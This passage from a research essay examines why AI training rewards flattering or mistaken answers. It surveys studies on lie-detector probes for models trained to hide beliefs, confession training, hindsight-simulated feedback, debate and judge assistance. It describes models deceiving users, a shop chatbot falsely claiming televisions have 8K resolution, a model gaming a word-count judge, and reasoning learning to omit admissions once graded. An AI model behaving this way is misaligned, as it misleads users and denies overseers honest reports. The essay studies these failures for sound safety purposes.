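*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a related problem in the models that researchers use to test lie detectors. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence by reflex. The study reviewed seven families of publicly available models and found limited evidence that they held beliefs that contradicted their supposed lies.

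The researchers therefore trained 13 new models and looked for signs of the hidden belief. They trained some to assume that the user was female and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, such a model used the feminine *allée*, although nobody had mentioned the user's sex. On new tasks of this sort, the models acted on the assumed sex 60 percent of the time in one version and 78 percent in another.

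The table compares three detectors on models instructed to lie about trivia and on the models trained to conceal something. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
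| Probe applied as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

An AUROC of 0.75 means the probes still scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but the cut-off chosen on ordinary answers no longer separated the two well. Training doesn't explain all the poor results, because the first and third detectors also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues simply instructed a model to hide the user's sex. The second did well in that case (0.85), so training probably did cause its decline.

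Testing lie detectors is also circular, and better probes won't change that. To establish that a test model is lying, researchers must find out what it really believes in some other way, so they can test detectors only on lies they can already detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may help as one tool among several.

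### Confessions and written reasoning

A developer can also reward the model for admitting its faults. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training at OpenAI in which a model first answers and then writes a *confession* about whether the answer did what it should have. The confession earns reward only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

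A model can have reason to confess honestly even if the judge of its confession is as easy to fool as the judge of its answer. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of solving a task properly and a 50 percent chance of getting away with a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model can point to exactly what it did, which the judge can easily check. If an honest admission convinces that judge more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than a second deception, which would again succeed only half the time.

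Barak and colleagues tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. During training, the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers, while the model's confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100 percent. Nobody had to supply correct answers for this training.

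This is promising for a model that still holds the true answer, since it could write the letter and then admit that it rests on a mistake about tax. But Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. A model that has come to share its judges' mistake can't confess it, because it doesn't hold the true answer.

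Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal what they worked out. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, another AI that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

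### Telling silence from shared error

A model that knows and doesn't say should behave differently from one that has adopted its judges' mistake, but not on the question the judges graded, where both write the letter. A test has to start before the approval training and look elsewhere afterwards:

1. Ask the original model each question several times, without any opinion in the prompt, and keep the questions it consistently answers correctly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses five tries to establish such a "default belief". This excludes answers the model never had.
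2. Fit a truth probe to the original model and freeze it, as *Social Priors* (2026) did before further training.
3. Train one copy on the verdicts of judges who share a mistake, and another on the verdicts of experts.
4. Give both copies tasks that require the true answer without asking for it, of a kind the judges never graded. Then apply the frozen probe, and finally train the copies briefly on honesty about unrelated subjects.

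For the tax question, the two accounts predict:

| Check on the copy trained by mistaken judges | If it knows and doesn't say | If it shares the error |
|---|---|---|
| A payroll spreadsheet it writes | Applies 40 percent only above 50,000 | Applies 40 percent to the whole salary |
| Frozen probe on "the raise will leave him worse off" | False | True |
| Frozen probe on the negation of that statement | True | False |
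| Honesty training that never mentions tax | Correct advice returns | The mistake remains |

The prompts must not contain part of the answer, because Cooney and colleagues warn that this could create the belief the test is looking for. The last row also needs a control, because honesty training might be too weak to bring the answer back. A quirky model that gives the wrong tax advice only on cue would work, since it demonstrably still has the right answer. If the same honesty training restores correct advice in the quirky model but not in the copy trained by mistaken judges, that copy has probably adopted their mistake.

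## Can judging be arranged so that informing wins approval?

A model that has adopted its judges' mistake needs better verdicts, but the judges don't have to be better informed to give them. If the man with the raise had accepted it and seen that his payslip was about 167 higher than last month's, he might well prefer the correction to the refusal letter, although he would know no more about tax brackets than before. So the fault may lie partly in how developers collect verdicts. They can change who judges, when they judge, what help they get and what they are asked to judge.

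### Asking someone else

The easiest change is to have someone other than the asker judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues' author-coupling conjecture implies that this would help, but the evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually chose the correction when they judged answers to other people's misconceptions, and the public datasets differ roughly as one would expect if askers were more lenient judges. But nobody seems to have had askers and outsiders judge the same pairs of answers.

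An outsider may also judge no better than the asker. In the experiment with the Expert and the Populist, people who worked from a stranger's answers picked the Expert about as rarely as people who worked from their own. And an outsider doesn't know what the asker knows about himself, such as whether he receives income-tested benefits.

A broader panel helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose 60 percent of judges in one country prefer the letter, but only 30 percent do in another, where schools teach how tax brackets work. On a panel drawn equally from both, 45 percent prefer the letter, so training now favours the correction. The broader panel can also do harm, because the newcomers will outvote some of the first country's judges on questions those judges answer better.

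### Waiting for the result

Suppose that 70 percent of judges prefer a pleasing but wrong answer to the correct one when they first read the two, and that only 30 percent still prefer it after seeing what came of it. Under the rule that links rewards to choices, the first group of verdicts gives the pleasing answer a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The second gives the correct answer the same lead. If the model starts out giving the pleasing answer 40 percent of the time, training changes that share as follows:

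| | With $\beta = 1$ | With $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts given at once | 61% | 95% |
| Verdicts given after the result | 22% | 2% |

The judges and the training procedure are the same in both rows.

In this example, training favours the correct answer only if more than half the judges see the result before giving their verdicts. If a random quarter of them do, 60 percent of all verdicts still favour the pleasing answer, and with $\beta = 0.25$ the trained model gives that answer 77 percent of the time.

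The results of advice can take years to appear, and it is hard to justify giving people bad advice just to collect their later ratings of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the results in *RLHS*. In their main test, a customer at an online shop needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the shop's chatbot can see the details of the three products available. The customer asks it questions, then buys one product or nothing.

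A judge who rates the chatbot straight after the conversation has to predict how the television will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by praising the television. In the hindsight version, another language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the judge rates the service knowing the simulated outcome. The developers can keep the conversation out of the simulating model's prompt, so a false claim by the chatbot, such as that the television has 8K resolution, doesn't affect the simulation. The simulation may still be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour.

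Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons. A larger Llama model played both the customers and the judge, so the training used no human verdicts. They scored each purchase by its *true utility*, which was −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

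One model trained on immediate verdicts scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. At least 71 percent of them must have bought something that lacked what they needed. In one conversation, a model trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. A hindsight-trained model told the same customer that none of them had it. Hindsight training raised average utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, so the method didn't depend on a much more capable simulator.

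The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who chose whether to ask about the required feature or the price and then saw a reply prepared in advance:

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product had the feature | 2.65 | 3.71 |
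| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots look equally good in the first row, which is a problem for any developer who relies on a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. The row also shows that people didn't particularly mind hearing the truth, since the hindsight-trained chatbot lost only 0.05 points of immediate approval, which is well within the noise.

The experiment was limited. It used only ten shopping scenarios, the purchases weren't real, and a result such as whether a television has 8K resolution is much clearer than most. The training carried over a little to other subjects. On a benchmark of hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported claims, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate verdicts. A measure of how far answers shifted with the user's preferences improved only slightly,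 from 0.685 to 0.667.

Liang and colleagues also prove how closely a judge with $N$ steps of hindsight approximates one who sees everything that follows. Let $\gamma$ be the weight that each step carries relative to the one before, and let $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ be the best and worst a single step can be. The consequences the judge hasn't seen can change the comparison between two answers by at most

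$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best and worst steps differ by 1, this is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and about 1.1 with twenty. Waiting longer keeps reducing it, but slowly if the distant future matters nearly as much as the present.

Judging advice in hindsight can also reward bad advice when bad results are rare. Suppose a homeowner asks whether to skip fire insurance that costs 1,000 a year, and his house, worth 300,000, has a 1 percent chance of burning down each year. He should buy the policy, since his expected loss without it is 3,000 a year. But after a year, 99 of every 100 homeowners advised to skip it are 1,000 better off and pleased with the advice. A preference comparison counts the one who lost his house as a single vote. Developers could show judges many simulated years instead of one, provided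 the simulation gets the frequency of fires right.

### Giving the judge some help

A judge who has to decide before the result is known might do better with two advisers than with one. In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers. Earlier experiments found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser, but the experimenters had assigned the single adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems are usually right, and judges who know this may simply believe them.

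Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested judges in that position. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model whose initial answer was correct on three of the four. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

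The participants' final answers were right 71 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69, a difference that could be due to chance. But the arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs repeating, although an earlier study with AI judges found the same pattern.

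Accuracy is a misleading measure if the verdicts will be used to train the model. A judge who accepts every answer is right 75 percent of the time, but he rewards right and wrong answers equally, so the model learns nothing from his verdicts. Recchia and colleagues' participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's initial answer was wrong, so they backed that answer in at most 63 percent of those cases. Their overall accuracy implies that they backed it about 82 percent of the time when it was right. These judges therefore provide better training data than the one who always defers, despite their lower accuracy.

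Some of that advantage came from luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the correct answer when the participant asked it again. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's answers, pieced the correct answer together from several questions, or both. They would find fewer contradictions with a more consistent model.

In the second study, checking GPT-4's answers online made evaluators more confident that it was right, even when it was wrong. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and the reasons for it, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Their confidence rose even among those who earned an extra 15 dollars for each correct answer.

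Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. In one question, judges had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed in a single word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Confirming that the AI had correctly translated "at the funeral" would not help a judge choose between them, because both versions contain those words.

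Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. They were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without the list. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. Ten other people researched the answers without seeing anything from GPT-4 and also scored 73 percent. Two of these ten did better than all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. So seeing the AI's answer did not raise average accuracy, and it may have kept the best researchers from finding the mistakes.

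These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier study, in which people who talked to a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who continued past one exchange were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. That benefit shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

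Developers could also attach a written critique to each answer. For the refusal letter, one sentence on how tax brackets work might be enough, because the judge can look that up. But if the critic is a model trained on whether judges believe its critiques, it has the same incentive as the model it criticises, and it might learn to write persuasive critiques of correct answers.

### Remedies for biased human advisers

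Lawyers and regulators have faced a similar choice of remedies for much longer. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, compared several of them by having 743 people guess the value of coins in six jars from small photographs. Most of them also got advice, which Robertson took from an earlier experiment in which advisers had handled the jars. Some of those advisers had earned more when their clients guessed accurately, and others when their clients guessed high. He measured how far each guess was from what the advisers paid for accuracy privately believed:

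| Advice | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | $9.76 |
| One biased adviser, with his pay disclosed | $6.49 |
| One biased adviser, with nothing disclosed | $4.85 |
| One unbiased adviser, with nothing disclosed | $4.71 |
| One unbiased adviser, with his pay disclosed | $3.56 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, with nothing disclosed | $3.97 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, with both disclosed | $2.75 |

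Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual legal remedy, made things worse when people had nobody else to ask. In the earlier experiment, biased advisers inflated their advice more when they knew the client would get a warning, possibly because they felt the warning excused them. Robertson's participants didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the inflation. Telling them that such advice ran 7.68 dollars too high on average didn't help either. Some subtracted that amount, but others ignored the adviser and used their own much worse guesses.

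**Unbiased second opinions** worked best. People who had one could use the disclosure to decide which adviser to follow. Recchia and colleagues' participants also got two opposing views, but both came from the same model, and they had no indication of which to trust. This may be why two arguments helped them less than two advisers helped Robertson's participants. A developer who wants to apply this remedy to AI would need a second source that gains nothing from the judge's approval.

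Robertson's experiment included advisers who were paid for accuracy, but he didn't test **pay by results** as a way to reform existing advisers. Advice from those paid for accuracy was more useful to people who knew how the advisers were paid (an error of $3.56 instead of $4.71). Hindsight feedback applies the same remedy to a model by making its reward depend on how its advice turned out. Liang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that the remedy can change the adviser itself, because they trained chatbots with and without hindsight feedback and compared them.

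**Blinding** means hiding from an expert which answer would please whoever is paying. Robertson has proposed it for expert witnesses, who wouldn't know which side had hired them, but he didn't test it with the jars. With a model, the developer could remove the user's opinion from a question before passing it on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user. But blinding is hard to apply to the man who asks how to turn down his raise politely, because removing his mistake would leave hardly any question to answer.

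Robertson also found that people can't tell when they need help. Those with no adviser were the most confident and the least accurate, while those with two advisers and full disclosure were the least confident and the most accurate. The people who most need a second opinion will therefore probably not get one if they have to request it or pay for it. An AI developer can supply one to every judge automatically, which is easier than persuading patients to see another doctor.

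However, warning everyone is risky. People's average error was $4.77 when unbiased advice came with a false warning that the adviser had a conflict of interest, compared with $3.56 when they knew his interests matched theirs. A general notice that AI systems tend to flatter could similarly lead people to reject corrections they should accept.

### Rewarding correction where the user is wrong

Developers can also keep the same judges and change what the reward model learns from them. If judges always choose correctly and 80 percent of users' claims are true, the agreeing answer wins 80 percent of the comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn to score agreement $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 points, higher than disagreement. Training on that score produces a model that flatters users, even though no judge rewarded flattery. If the developer balances the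 data so that half the claims are false, agreement wins half the time and gets no bonus.

Balancing the number of true and false claims prevents a false inference from sound verdicts, but it doesn't fix the judges' mistakes. If judges choose the agreeing answer for 90 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones, that answer still wins 75 percent of the balanced comparisons. The developer then has to overrule the judges on the false claims or, as Shapira and colleagues propose, penalize agreement. Either way, someone has to know which claims are false.

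Balancing also has a drawback if the reward model never learns to recognise false claims. It will then reward agreement with a well-informed user no more than agreement with a mistaken one, even though most users' claims may well be true.

### Reasoning that nobody grades

Developers also have to decide whether to grade the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Grading it could seem useful, because the reasoning might reveal flattery that is hard to detect in the answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see this reasoning.

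Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that the man would be 2,000 better off with the raise but will like the letter more, and then drafts the letter. Suppose also that users give the letter 1 point and the correction 0, and that a grader who reads the reasoning deducts 2 points for such an admission. The letter with the admission scores −1, the correction 0, and the letter without the admission 1. Training therefore teaches the model to keep writing the letter but leave out the admission. If no grader sees the reasoning, the letter scores 1 with or without the admission, so the model gains nothing by leaving it out.

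The letter wins approval in both cases. Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't win informing more approval, but it leaves a record from which the developer may discover that the judging has gone wrong. The developer then has to fix the judging, for instance by deducting points for the letter. If he instead keeps retraining until the reasoning looks innocent, he is grading the reasoning.

Even ungraded reasoning can change, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, and training that changes one may affect the other.

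### When no result ever appears

Judging after the result is in works only if the judge can recognise that result. Antibiotics don't cure colds, but a patient whose cold has cleared up may think even better of them than he did when they were prescribed. Liang and colleagues' theorem bounds the effect of consequences that haven't happened yet, but it assumes that the judge can tell how good or bad the earlier ones were.

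Missed opportunities are especially hard to see. In Liang and colleagues' test with real people, participants who didn't buy anything got no further information before giving their second rating, so they would not have marked down a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. The man who turns down his raise also gets no sign of what he missed, because his next payslip is what he expected.

A simulation can show him the payslip he would have received. But it has to apply tax brackets correctly. If it contains the same mistake he made, it will show him 8,000 worse off and confirm his preference for the letter. If it is right, the simulation supplies the correct answer, and he contributes only the judgment that he would rather have the extra 2,000, which he is well qualified to make.

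That division of labour is useful as long as some person, or some system people have reason to trust, knows what would happen. The SmartVault's owner has no such person or system. If a robber has left a screen showing the diamond, a simulation of next year's camera recording will also show a diamond, and a larger panel watching the video will agree that it is there. An opposing advocate could tell them about the screen, but another could deny it just as confidently, and they have no way to check.
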